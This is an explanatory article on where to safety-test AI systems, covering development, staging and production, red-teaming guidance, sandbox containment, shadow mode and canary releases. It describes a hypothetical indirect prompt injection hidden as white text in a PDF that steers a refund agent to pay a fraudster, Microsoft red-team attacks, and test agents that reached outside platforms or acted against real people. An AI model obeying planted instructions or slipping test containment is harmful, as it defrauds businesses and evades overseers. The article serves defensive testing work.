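# Testing environments for AI systems: what development, staging and production can each reveal about safety

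## How an AI system differs in development, staging and production

A testing environment consists of the machines a piece of software runs on during a test, the other programs it exchanges data with, the records it can read, and the people using it. Developers can test an AI system in three main environments: development, where they build it; staging, a copy of the surroundings it will eventually work in; and production, the live service that the public uses. The choice affects safety because a system can behave well in one environment and badly in another, and because a test that involves a live service can itself do damage. Specialists disagree about where most safety testing should happen. Some would keep it well away from anything live, while others think only the live system gives trustworthy results. A newer proposal is to replay records of real use to a model before its release.

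### The three environments in ordinary software

The three environments and their names come from software engineering. The development environment is where programmers build and change a system; it has no real users and may be a single laptop. The staging environment is a copy of production used for testing before release. Production is the live environment, where real people use the system and its actions have real effects. A new version passes through them in that order, and many organisations add steps in between, with names that vary by company.

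A mistake that breaks the development environment delays a programmer by a few hours, but the same mistake in production reaches customers immediately. Engineers therefore try to catch mistakes before production and usually keep the previous version ready to restore.

All this depends on fidelity, which is how closely a test environment matches production in the respects that affect behaviour. Web developers have an old rule, described in The Twelve-Factor App's *Dev/prod parity*, of running the same type and version of each supporting service, such as a database, in every environment. A programmer who breaks this rule may run SQLite, a lightweight database, on a laptop while the live service runs the heavier PostgreSQL. Software libraries hide nearly all the differences between the two, but small incompatibilities remain and cause code that passed every test in development or staging to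 fail in production.

Few organisations reproduce production fully in every test environment. The British public-health body UKHSA tells its teams to use stand-ins for outside services in the earlier environments, and asks for production's configuration and all of its real connections only in the last environment before release. That seems a reasonable compromise, since stand-ins are cheap and cannot hurt anyone, but it means that most testing doesn't involve the real services.

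Governments have applied the same scheme to AI. Australian federal agencies follow the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025), which has one statement on staging and another on production. In staging, agencies should mirror production's "configurations, libraries, and dependencies" as far as the use case requires. An engineer can copy all of these from one machine to another, but the list does not include the people who will use the system or what they will type into it. For production, the standard uses "must" instead of "should". Under *Statement 35*, agencies must check the entire system, including code, model and data, before rolling out a new version, and must roll it out in phases, for instance to a small share of users first (a canary release).

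### Attacking a system in each environment

Much safety testing is done by red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf to find failures. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), an official handbook for companies that build on large language models, divides red teaming into three types according to where it happens. These are production (which the guide calls the "in-operation environment"), staging, which is for finding defects under conditions similar to production, and the development environment, where developers build the system. The institute published the first edition in September 2024 and version 1.10 in March 2025, after trying the method on a system that looks up documents to answer questions.

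Anyone who opens the handbook hoping for a balance sheet of the three environments will find a lopsided one. Nearly all the specific advice in its section on scope (6.3.3) concerns what can go wrong in production:

- Attack traffic adds load, and the service may get worse for everybody else.
- The attack can also interfere with the defences and alarms around the system, so the red team has to arrange for someone to lift certain protections, or at least warn the people concerned.
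- If the system learns from its users as it runs, hostile inputs can degrade it. The parties should discuss in advance how far they could restore its earlier state.
- Services may stop unexpectedly, so the scope of the test needs the agreement of everyone it could affect.

Where red teaming in production is difficult, the Institute advises considering staging or development instead, and being prepared for results that differ from those in production. It does not list the advantages of each environment separately.

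Readers can infer some differences between the environments from other chapters. The exercise tests how well a system withstands malicious users in operation, and testing in production shows this directly. Testing in development can give attackers access to the system's internals. The Institute distinguishes black-box testing, in which the attacker knows nothing about the system's internals, from white-box testing, in which the attacker has the design and perhaps the model's internal numbers. A white-box attacker can tailor prompts to those numbers and so test the defences harder. One of the Institute's examples pairs a black-box attack on production with a white-box attack on development. Developers can also flood a private system with requests to see whether it collapses, which the Institute rules out for a commercial service shared with other customers.

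The Japan AI Safety Institute advises holding the first round of red teaming before release, yet it seems to prefer testing in production. A system has no live users before release, so most first rounds will in practice take place in the fallback environments, where the Institute warns that results may differ. The precautions for production tests also make them somewhat less realistic. In an annex, the Institute suggests that a red team may ask colleagues to switch off monitoring temporarily or to ignore alerts. This prevents a false emergency, but it also removes monitoring or responses to alerts that a real attacker would face.

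### What can change between environments

An ordinary web application differs between staging and production mainly in its settings and data, but an AI system has more parts that can vary. One is the serving stack, the software and hardware that turn the trained model into a running service. It includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company writes and the software adds to each user's message. Most companies also add safeguards, which are filters, monitors and limits outside the trained model. If the model uses tools, such as a search engine or a payment function, and takes many steps by itself to complete a task, it is an agent, and its mistakes can include actions as well as text.

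The entries below are typical. Individual companies depart from every row.

| What can differ | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Snapshots from partway through training, or rival candidates | The version up for release | The released version, until the next update |
| Safeguards | Often off or reduced | On, with production settings if the copy is good | On, though staff may relax some for a test |
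| System prompt | A draft, or none | The intended text | The intended text plus later edits |
| Tools and permissions | None, or simple stand-ins | Working tools connected to fake services | Real tools with real credentials |
| Stored data and memory | A few invented records | Invented or anonymised records, short histories | Customers' records and long histories |
| Users | Developers and their scripts | Testers and red teams | Anyone, attackers included |
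| Volume of use | As many runs as the developer cares to pay for | Bursts during test periods | Continuous |
| Effects of actions | None outside the machine, if the isolation holds | Changes to fake accounts | Money moves and messages arrive |

The model tested in development often differs from the one in production. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, more than 100 outside red teamers worked for several months with snapshots from various stages of training and safety work, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A flaw in an early snapshot may be gone by release, and later training may introduce a new one. Models in development may not have completed their safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out. Developers also sometimes weaken the safeguards on purpose, as in the internal hacking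 tests that OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* mentions, because a filter that blocks every dangerous answer also prevents testers from seeing what the model can do.

The lower rows of the table matter most for agents. The Digital Transformation Agency's addendum on agents (2026), which extends the Australian standard to them, defines an agent's environment broadly as the systems, data sources, infrastructure, connections and rules that make up its working context. Agencies must test whether an agent picks the right tool, passes accurate values to it and stays within its access limits, and how well it retrieves and updates stored information. A test in which the model has no tools and an empty memory can't reveal any of this.

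Several parts of an AI system usually change at once between environments, which makes unexpected results hard to explain. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request in development but refuses it in staging. A filter may have blocked the request, the system prompt may have led the model to refuse, or the model may have had three more weeks of safety training. To find the cause, a tester has to change one thing at a time, and few release schedules allow time for that.

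### Why small differences matter more for AI

Ordinary software also has unrepeatable bugs and unexpected inputs, but AI systems have them to a much greater degree. A tax calculator given the same figures and tax tables returns the same answer every time, whereas a language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. The Japan AI Safety Institute therefore concludes that an attack that fails in a red-teaming exercise may succeed later in production.

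Suppose an attack works on one attempt in fifty, and each attempt is independent. A red team that tries it ten times has about an 82 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰) of never seeing it succeed. Bringing that chance below 5 per cent takes about 150 attempts. This is why the Japan AI Safety Institute tells red teams to decide in advance what counts as a successful attack and how many times they will repeat it, and to log the conditions of each run. Even a faithful repetition can give a different result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes replays in which staff put a model back into situations where it had earlier taken unwanted actions. The model would not necessarily take them again, partly because of randomness and partly because staff could not rebuild the situations perfectly.

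AI systems are also harder to test because their inputs are less restricted. A tester can work through the odd cases on a website's refund form, which has a box for the order number, a box for the amount and a menu of reasons, but a chat window accepts any sentence in any language, with any file attached. Attackers have put forbidden requests into Morse code, and a filter that blocks a word in text may let through a picture of the same word. Nobody can test every input, so the Institute recommends starting with the harms that would matter most in the particular business and asking people who know that business (doctors and pharmacists, for a medical system) what those harms are. It also warns that real attackers may succeed even if every attack in an exercise fails.

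Testing a model alone can give a wrong picture of how safe the system around it is. Many companies rent their model from another firm and reach it over the internet through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. Even if the supplier has tested the model thoroughly, the renter's system may not be secure, so the Institute wants red teams to attack the whole system. Its recurring example is a system in which the model writes commands for a computer's operating system and another program executes them. Someone who tests the model alone sees a line of text, but in the full system the same line can shut down a server. Testing the model alone can also overstate the danger, since an output filter may catch the harmful content it produces. The Institute therefore divides an attack into three steps: getting the malicious input to the model, drawing a malicious output from it, and getting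 that output past the remaining checks to where it does damage. The Digital Transformation Agency similarly requires Australian agencies to keep testing and monitoring each agent and the agentic system as a whole.

Such gaps have been observed in practice. During limited use by its own staff in 2026, OpenAI saw a long-running model fail in ways that its existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. The company gave the general explanation that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. This is one company's account of one model, given without a failure rate and in support of its existing policy of releasing models step by step. It still shows that a respectable set of tests can miss problems that a modest amount of real work reveals. Evaluation awareness adds a complication that databases never posed, because a model may recognise that it is being tested.

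### One malicious document in three environments

In a hypothetical case, an online shop runs a customer-service agent that can look up orders, read documents that customers upload, and issue refunds of up to $200 without human approval. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and uploads the receipt as a PDF. The PDF also contains a line of white text on a white background, instructing the agent to send $180 to a different card and close the case. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, instead of typing them into the chat.

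In development, a programmer copies the text of the PDF into a prompt and reads the model's reply. The refund tool is not connected. The model may say that the refund is on its way, or it may flag a suspicious instruction in the document. The programmer can run the test 150 times in a morning, reword the system prompt, and run it again to measure how often the model's replies comply with the attacker's instruction. Because the programmer pasted the text in by hand, a high rate is a false alarm if the shop's PDF reader would have dropped the white letters. A low rate may be no more reliable, because the live system prompt might include an instruction to settle complaints quickly that the development draft lacks.

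In staging, the red team uploads the actual file. It goes through the real PDF reader and input filter, and the agent works under the intended system prompt with a refund tool connected to fake accounts. The log shows whether the agent called the refund tool, for how much, and to which card. This is better evidence than the agent's reply, because a model can write a sensible message to the customer and still make the payment, or announce a refund without calling the tool. But the test accounts are tidier than real ones, and the fake payment service may approve whatever it receives, whereas the real one might refuse to refund a card that had not paid for the lamp. The permissions may also differ, for example if someone raised the live agent's refund limit to $500 during the Christmas rush and forgot to lower it.

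In production, $180 leaves the shop's bank account unless the payment company stops it. Staging can reveal little about whether anyone would notice, since it is no one's job to watch fake money. In production, an accountant going through the day's refunds or a fraud alert might catch the payment, or it might go unnoticed for a month. A red team can find out by running the test on the live system, with its own card to receive the payment, as long as it hasn't warned the finance department first. Even at one success in fifty, a criminal who gets there before the red team and uploads the file 500 times can expect about ten refunds, or $1,800.

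The shop could ease the move to production with shadow mode, in which the new agent runs on live inputs and engineers record its outputs without acting on them. No money would move, but the shop also wouldn't learn whether the accountant was paying attention.

### The stages at a frontier laboratory

Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, divide the release process a little differently because they build the model as well as a service around it. Their stages are roughly as follows.

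1. In the training environment the model learns, often by attempting tasks, and its behaviour is still changing.
2. In an evaluation sandbox, staff test a snapshot of the model. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment meant to confine what a model under test can reach.
3. In staff use, employees of the laboratory put the model to work on their own tasks.
4. In a restricted release, selected customers or outside testers get access.
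5. In a general release, anyone who accepts the terms can use it.

Companies group these stages in different ways. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides them into research, where the task is to contain models in sandboxes; internal deployment, where it is to test alignment and watch behaviour closely; and external deployment, where it is to guard against misuse and misalignment at scale. The later part of the sequence is usually called staged deployment. Fortune (2025) gives the example of a small group of internal testers trying a model before a larger set of users gets it. Testing takes place at more than one stage. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the laboratories' published safety policies specify when evaluations must take place, for example during training, before deployment and after it.

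The training environment and the sandbox are both development environments. Engineers build a sandbox to isolate a model from the outside world, whereas they build a staging environment to resemble that world. One setting can do both, and a laboratory has to attempt this if it wants to see how an agent would behave on the internet without giving it access.

Staff use is small-scale production by the definition above, because the users, files and servers are real and the model's actions have consequences, though companies tend to describe it as a step before release. It is safer than release to customers because the users are few, work for the company and can report problems to the people who built the model. In the 2026 episode, OpenAI paused its employees' access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions, and then restored limited access. Pausing access would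 have been a much bigger decision with millions of customers.

Most businesses, like the shop with the refund agent, start development with a model that a laboratory has already put into general release. The laboratory has never seen the shop's refund tool, so it cannot rehearse attacks on it. The shop can generally attack the model only from outside, because black-box testing is basically the only option for a commercial model, as the Japan AI Safety Institute notes. The shop's results can also go out of date. The Institute lists model updates and system prompt changes among the occasions for a new round of red teaming, and because the shop rents the model, it does not always decide when the model is updated.

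## The case for testing away from live systems

If a red team successfully attacks the shop's refund agent on the live service, the agent pays out real money. The same attack on a copy with fake accounts would cost the shop nothing. Many security specialists therefore want to use isolated copies for any test that could damage a system, expose private records or reach someone else's computers. This still allows gentler checks in production, such as a canary release.

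### Tests that have to do damage

This preference is older than today's AI. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) warn in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that any test that touches a system directly can halt it unexpectedly. They rate penetration testing, in which testers break into a system with its owner's permission, as a high risk to the owner's network because it uses real attacks on production systems and data. Given the cost and the possible damage, they think doing it once a year may be enough. For techniques likely to knock a service offline, they generally prefer to test on non-production systems.

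Sparing the live system also affects what testers can learn. Scarfone and colleagues observe that organisations tend to avoid techniques that disrupt their systems, while attackers use whatever works. A test on a live system is then milder than the attack it imitates. On a copy, the red team can play a dishonest administrator who deletes the order history. (The handbook's advice is to include worst cases of this kind.)

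Testers can attack the live system and stop just before the step that would do damage. This shows that the damage was possible, which is often all the owner needs to know. It doesn't show how far the damage would have spread or whether the backups would have worked. To find out whether it could recover from an agent that wipes its order history, an online shop has to wipe an order history and try to restore it, which it can do on a copy of the system.

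In *Testing Production Systems Safely* (2009), the penetration testers Türpe and Eichler draw on their experience to describe the precautions that production requires and a laboratory does not. Testers can choose test cases and techniques carefully, partly isolate some subsystems, and make organisational arrangements. These precautions make live testing feasible, but the first two also narrow its scope, because testers leave out the roughest techniques and cut some of the connections along which a real attack might spread.

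### Why testers switch safeguards off

Some AI tests are hazardous because the model runs with some of its safeguards off. This is often true of dangerous-capability tests, which measure the most a model can do in a field such as hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, works under "deliberately permissive conditions", according to its *Incident Report* of August 2026. AISI's agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had turned off the model suppliers' cyber classifiers, which detect and block help with hacking.

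Suppose a model can solve 60 out of 100 hacking exercises, and a filter blocks nine in ten of the successful attempts. With the filter on, testers see about six successes, a result that depends as much on the filter as on the model. A criminal who gets around the filter, or who steals the model and runs it without one, can get all 60. Anyone who planned their defences around six would have badly underestimated the threat.

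A laboratory can hardly run such a test on its public service. Turning the filters off there would turn them off for customers too, unless engineers built a separate unfiltered route, which outsiders might find. Without the filters, the test environment has to prevent the harm they would have blocked. AISI acknowledges that its test conditions differ from those in which the public uses these models. Its results are best read as estimates of the most a model could do, and they are a poor guide to what an ordinary user could get from the finished product.

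### Resetting the copy and repeating the test

Scarfone and colleagues point out that a successful attack may change the target network's security, and that testers who get into one machine can install tools there to help them reach others. A second attempt then starts with the system in a different state. At the shop, after one fraudulent refund in production, the agent's memory might contain a closed case for that customer, the payment company might have blocked the card, and the accountant might be reading every refund twice. In a copy of the system, engineers can restore a saved snapshot and start each attempt from the same point.

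This matters most when someone wants to know whether a fix worked. Suppose the shop rewrites its system prompt, hoping to cut the attack's success rate from one in 50 to one in 200. If the rewrite does that, a thousand attempts before the change would produce about 20 successes and a thousand after it about five, a gap that chance alone would rarely create. Running those attempts in production would cost the shop about 25 refunds of $180, or $4,500, and the service would have to handle 2,000 hostile uploads alongside its customers' receipts.

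Restoring the snapshot keeps everything the same except the prompt and the model's own randomness, so the team can attribute a large difference in results to the new prompt. On the live service, the difference might come from a new fraud rule or a busier week.

### Other people's records and computers

A copy can also run on invented data. Scarfone and colleagues advise organisations to consider a non-production system with false records whenever a test could show Social Security numbers or card details to unauthorised people. Tests of agents tend to expose data to more such people, because someone has to read the log of an agent's session to judge what it did, including any customer record it opened. The readers may include engineers, graders and an outside contractor.

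The handbook also advises, in a footnote, that testers given a list of internet addresses to attack should first check that the organisation controls all the public ones. A human tester can work down the checked list, but an agent chooses its own next step. If it has an open internet connection, the list is only an instruction, which it may not follow. This danger became clear in July 2026, when the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, drew attention to an OpenAI test in which models had accessed Hugging Face, an outside platform for AI researchers. The same month, AISI found that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people.

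### How to contain a hazardous test

On 12 November 2026 the Australian agency published *Securing AI testing environments*, detailed advice for organisations that test AI either to measure how well a model can hack or to fit a model into their own cyber defences. The advice concentrates on higher-risk tests, in which the model can run code or has tools, credentials or network access, or in which staff have reduced or disabled its safeguards to see the full extent of its abilities. The Directorate wrote it mainly for the senior people who authorise such tests, such as chief information security officers.

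Much of the advice concerns what the Directorate calls the AI testing harness. The harness is the set of controls, tools, monitoring, working procedures and supporting machines that staff use to manage, restrict, observe and evaluate a model during a test. It is broader than a sandbox, so even a good sandbox would be a poor harness if nobody watched the logs.

The first recommended action is threat modelling, which here means working out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. For example, before a test in which an agent attacks a mock company network, the team might list everything the agent can access and find a connection to a public software library, which the agent needs for downloading programs. The same connection may also allow uploads, so the team can download the programs itself, put them inside the test network and remove the connection.

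No team will think of everything, so it also helps to limit the damage an oversight can do. The Directorate advises organisations to restrict agents' permissions and to use short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. An agent that finds a digital key in a day-old log file can do little with it if the key expired after an hour, whereas an engineer's personal key, borrowed for the test for convenience, might open the customer database for another year.

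Organisations should also rehearse their emergency shutdown and check that operators can stop a test or isolate the machines. A stop button may end the agent's main program but not a process that the agent started on a second machine, or the only person with the right password may be asleep. A drill with a harmless task is an easy way to find such problems. The Directorate wants organisations to fix the weaknesses they find after incidents and evaluations, and to use the lessons in designing later tests.

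The Directorate cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to manage the risk. This is probably the most important point in the document. A prompt that tells an agent to stay inside the test network works only if the agent complies, and at that stage nobody may know how reliably it does. In a capability test, staff may have turned off the built-in safeguards. If there is no network connection, whether the agent complies matters much less. Isolation can also fail, through a wrong setting or a flaw in the sandbox software, so it makes sense to follow the Directorate's advice on monitoring, incident planning and human oversight as well.

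The Directorate's advice is a set of instructions for people who run hazardous tests in an environment built for the purpose. It does not cover how to secure production environments in which agents operate, so it is not an argument that testing in production is wrong. A companion publication, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, deals with the wider risks of designing, deploying and running agents.

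### Microsoft's offline copy

An early exercise by Microsoft's internal red team shows how an offline copy can help an attacker. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* reported on a USENIX Enigma conference talk in which Hyrum Anderson, who worked on machine-learning security at the company, described the exercise. The team targeted a web portal for requesting computing resources. A machine-learning model behind the portal chose the physical computer to host each request, and one computer could host several at once.

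The team started with a valid login, assuming that a real attacker could get one by deceiving an employee. It then found that anyone could read the model's training data and key pieces of its data-collection process, which let it build its own version of the model. Working offline, it searched for combinations of requests that would lead the model to put too much on a single computer. Once it had a suitable request, the team logged in to the real service through a different account and obtained the resources. Programs that used a lot of processor time and memory could then starve everything else on the same machine.

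Anderson said the team worked offline, on a copy of the model, because it did not know what logging and monitoring surrounded the live one and wanted to plan the attack where nobody could see it. An actual intruder would have the same motive. Using a copy also spared the live service many failed attempts, though Anderson did not give protecting other users as the reason. The team still tested the attack on the live model. Anderson called the copy "likely not identical to the production model", so the team could not be sure the attack would work on the real one until it tried. AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, has an entry for what appears to be the same exercise, which lists both offline and online steps against an internal service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

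The exercise gives mixed support to the case for isolation. Even a rough copy, built from whatever an outsider could read, was good enough to develop a working attack, but the testers still wanted to use the live system at the end.

### What a copy leaves out

People who favour testing on isolated copies generally admit that these tests can reveal only what the copy reproduces. Scarfone and colleagues recommend duplicating production systems as one way to reduce risk, but they also write that test and production environments usually differ in practice, so testers who use the non-production system can miss vulnerabilities.

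Under Australia's federal standard, agencies should mirror production's configurations, libraries and dependencies in staging to narrow the gap between the two. They should also measure the AI system's performance there against metrics defined beforehand. Matching configurations would reveal the refund limit that someone at the shop raised for Christmas, if staff update the copy whenever they change the original. Metrics help with failures that somebody expected. If the shop measures response time and refund accuracy, it will notice a slow agent or a wrong amount, but it may not notice that the agent has begun to give out other customers' addresses.

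A failed attack on a copy is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the copy usually leaves something out. If the hidden text in the PDF makes the staging agent issue a refund, the shop has a flaw to fix wherever production contains the same parts. But an attack that fails in staging may still work on the live agent, perhaps because the live agent's memory holds a long, friendly history with the customer that the staging agent's lacked.

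Dangerous-capability tests suffer less from this problem. Whether a model can write a working attack program does not depend on the shop's refund limit or its customers' habits, so testers can leave out most of production. But they do have to reproduce the attacker's circumstances, which makes the test harder to isolate. A model tested without internet access may perform worse than it would in a criminal's hands. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI gave its agents internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have. AISI has since put tighter controls on that access.

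## The case for testing on the production system

An online shop can copy its refund agent's code, settings and tools into a staging environment, but it can't copy its customers. They half-remember order numbers and send photos of the wrong item, and a few try things no tester thought of. People who favour testing in production argue that results from any other environment are only predictions of how the system will behave in use, and that someone still has to check them.

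A copy can also fall behind when developers update the model or the system prompt. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* points out that they do this regularly. A test on the live service always runs on the current version.

Serious advocates of testing on the production system think developers should catch the obvious faults in earlier tests, then expose the live system to real use a little at a time, counting failures as they go. Hardly anyone thinks testing should start with customers.

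### Testing through the customers' interface

Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* is a guide for companies that build products on LLMs. It recommends testing the underlying model first, usually through an API endpoint (an address to which programs send requests), to get an idea of the possible harms. Testers should then test the application, using the production user interface "as much as possible" because this comes closest to real use. They should also test with and without safeguards to find out how well the safeguards work.

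Results from a non-production endpoint still count as evidence, but they are provisional. Red teams that report them should state which endpoint they used, and Microsoft suggests that they consider testing again on the production endpoint or interface.

The interface can affect both whether an attack works and how much harm a reply can do. Suppose the shop's chat window cuts messages off after 2,000 characters and turns any web address in a reply into a clickable link. A long attack that works on the bare model may fail in the window because its malicious part falls after the cutoff. A reply containing a fraudster's web address looks like harmless text in an engineer's log, but on a customer's screen it links to a fake payment page.

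Microsoft's advice to test on the production interface can be followed without involving any customers. A red team can use the finished chat window the week before launch, or test through its own accounts afterwards. The users are still testers in both cases, even though the interface is real. Microsoft recommends including ordinary users who had no part in building the product alongside people with security experience. This helps, but someone testing a refund agent will probably behave differently from a customer who wants a refund.

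The company also warns against using a red team's examples to measure how common a harm is. A red team can show that the agent will pay a fraudster. The shop needs thousands of ordinary chats to find out how often the agent gives bad answers to honest customers, and those chats occur in production.

### Faults outside the model

Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 AI products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reviews that work and recommends attacking the whole system, not only the model. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends the same.

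One of their cases is an AI video-processing application that relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. An attacker could upload a crafted file that tricked the server into sending requests to internal machines the attacker couldn't reach directly. The attack did not depend on any fault in the model. The developers fixed the problem by updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network.

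In another operation, the team chained several weaknesses. It used prompts in a language with little training text to find the names of the system's internal functions. It then used an indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script calling those functions. Running the script extracted private user data.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite an attack on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot that Weiss and others discovered. An eavesdropper could accurately reconstruct encrypted replies from the lengths of the tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. The weakness lay in how the services transmitted replies, so studying the replies themselves would not have revealed it.

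These cases are strong evidence for testing the whole system but weaker evidence for testing it live, because a staging copy with the same old FFmpeg would have had the same vulnerability. But engineers who build a fresh copy tend to install the current version of everything, which makes the copy safer than the original. The live system also accumulates old components, forgotten settings and permissions that someone raised in a hurry, and people who don't know about these can't reproduce them in a copy.

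### Ordinary use and NIST's field tests

A lot of harm involves no attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose, and they point out that most AI safety research assumes hostile intent. A red team can play ordinary users, but only the kinds its members can imagine.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to study ordinary use systematically through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out the programme's three levels of testing. Model testing confirms that an application can do what its makers claim, red teaming puts it under stress, and field testing investigates how people engage with AI in regular use.

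*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The three scenarios were TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. Assessors annotated the dialogues and testers filled in questionnaires, so NIST had both an expert's judgement of each application and the impressions of people who had used it. These can differ, since a user may like a meal plan that a dietitian would reject.

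In its description of the programme, NIST expects field testing to show which content and functions people encountered, and whether, how often and for whom the interactions were beneficial or harmful. Suppose a meal planner handles nut allergies correctly whenever the user states the allergy in the first message. A model tester who always states it there will find no fault. In the field, a user may first mention a daughter's allergy in the ninth message, after the planner has suggested satay with peanut sauce. Only a test that includes such users can show how often the planner then fails to change the menu.

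NIST (2025) concluded from the pilot that evaluators can use all three levels of testing to gather expert judgements and users' perceptions, and combine them in a single structured summary. The pilot was a trial of the method on a handful of small applications, and it does not show how many failures field testing finds that the cheaper levels miss.

ARIA's field tests also take place outside production. NIST defines them as regular use in "pseudo-real world conditions". The users have agreed to take part, and they don't have to follow a poor meal plan if the system gives them one. To observe people with something at stake, a developer has to use the live service, and engineers can do this in several ways without exposing all users at once.

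### Shadow mode

The shop could test a new refund agent in shadow mode like this:

1. A customer writes in, and the current agent answers as usual.
2. The software sends a copy of the message to the new agent, along with the same order records.
3. The software records the new agent's reply and the tools it tries to use. It lets the agent look things up but blocks anything that would change a record or move money.
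4. Engineers compare what the two agents did.

The shop learns how quickly the new agent responds on a busy day, how often it crashes, how often it disagrees with the current one, and how many refunds it would have sent to the wrong card. These results come from real messages, including strange ones, at no risk to the people who wrote them, though someone has to store and read the extra logs.

Shadow mode cannot show how people react to outputs they never see. If the new agent asks for a photograph of the broken lamp, the customer never sees the request and will not send one. From the second message onwards, the customer is responding to the current agent, so the new agent is following a conversation that its own replies did not shape. Blocked actions cause a similar problem. When the new agent tries to issue a refund, engineers must either stop it there or make up a reply from the payment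 company, in which case everything the agent does afterwards depends on the made-up reply.

The method works better when a system's task ends with a single judgement, as it does for many medical systems. Doctors call this kind of test a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that predicted which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, had an obstruction. The model assessed new patients in real time, but clinicians could not see its predictions and so could not act on them.

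The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with an obstruction than to a randomly chosen patient without one. A perfect ranking scores 1. The model's AUC was 0.90 in its earlier evaluation but fell to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than random guessing.

Kwong and colleagues found that the new patients differed from those in the original data in age and in the proportions of obstructed kidneys on the left and right, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two separate sets of silent-trial patients. A careful engineer might have spotted the new image format without a trial, but the change in patients would have been harder to find any other way because it existed only in the new patients.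 The trial could not show whether doctors would have trusted a good prediction or overruled a bad one.

### A canary release of the refund agent

In a canary release, some customers read the new version's replies and receive its refunds, so the shop can observe complaints, abandoned chats and fraud, and see whether its accountant notices any problems. If all goes well, engineers increase the share of customers who get the new version in steps. The name comes from the canaries that miners used to carry underground to warn them of gas.

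How long the first step should last depends on how small a change the shop wants to detect. Suppose it handles 200,000 chats a day and the current agent gives a harmful reply in 0.5 per cent of them, for instance by revealing another customer's address. The shop sends 1 per cent of chats, or 2,000 a day, to the new version, and wants to know if the rate of harmful replies has risen to 1 per cent. A standard formula gives the number of chats it needs from each version:

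n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old rate (0.005) and p₂ is the rate the shop wants to be able to detect (0.01). The values of z₁ and z₂ come from the normal curve. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a two-sided 5 per cent test, which means a one-in-20 chance of a false positive in either direction when there is no real difference. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80 per cent power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The shop therefore needs 7.84 × 0.014875 ÷ 0.000025, or about 4,700 chats per version.

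At 2,000 chats a day, testing the new version takes a little over two days. If the new version is as bad as the shop fears, about 47 customers receive a harmful reply in that time. The old version would have given harmful replies to about half that many, so the test adds 23 or 24. Releasing the new version to everybody for the same period would have added about 2,350.

The shop can shorten the test a little by checking many more of the old version's 198,000 daily chats, which reduces the number it needs from the new version towards 3,100. But if the reviewer, whether a person or a program, catches only half of the harmful replies, the measured rates are only 0.25 and 0.5 per cent, and the shop needs about 9,400 chats per version. The test then takes nearly five days, and about 94 customers receive a harmful reply from the new version.

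Rarer harms take much longer to detect. To detect a rise from one chat in 100,000 to two, the shop would need about 2.35 million chats per version, which at 2,000 a day would take more than three years. It could finish in about three and a half weeks by sending half of all its chats to the new version. Either way, about 47 customers would suffer the harm. Under these test settings, that number is roughly the same for detecting a doubling in any uncommon harm, because the number of chats needed rises in proportion to the harm's rarity. Forty-seven rude replies may be tolerable, but if the harm is advice that puts someone in hospital, a sensible company will stop the test at the first case.

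A short canary release can also miss harms that take time to surface. A customer whose refund went to a criminal may not complain until the bank statement arrives, and by then the new version may be serving everyone.

### Randomised comparison

The calculation assumes that the two groups of customers are alike, which a canary release does not guarantee. Companies often release first to their own employees, or to one small country. If the shop tries the new agent in Ireland and complaints go up, the cause might be the agent or a postal strike in Dublin.

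A randomised comparison, or A/B test, deals with this by assigning customers to versions by chance. The software might turn each account number into a random-looking number between 1 and 100 and give the new version to everyone with a 1. Returning customers get the same version each time. Both versions run over the same days, so a sale or a postal strike affects both groups. The team decides beforehand which outcome to count and when to stop. If it instead checked every morning and stopped at the first significant difference, the risk of a false alarm would rise well above 5 per cent. Any difference too large to be due to chance then comes from the new version.

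Unlike shadow mode, this shows how the new agent affects people's behaviour. The shop can find out whether customers who get it write back more often, give up on valid claims or buy less the following month. It may find that a politer agent leads more people to accept a wrong refusal, which engineers would struggle to learn from the agent's replies alone.

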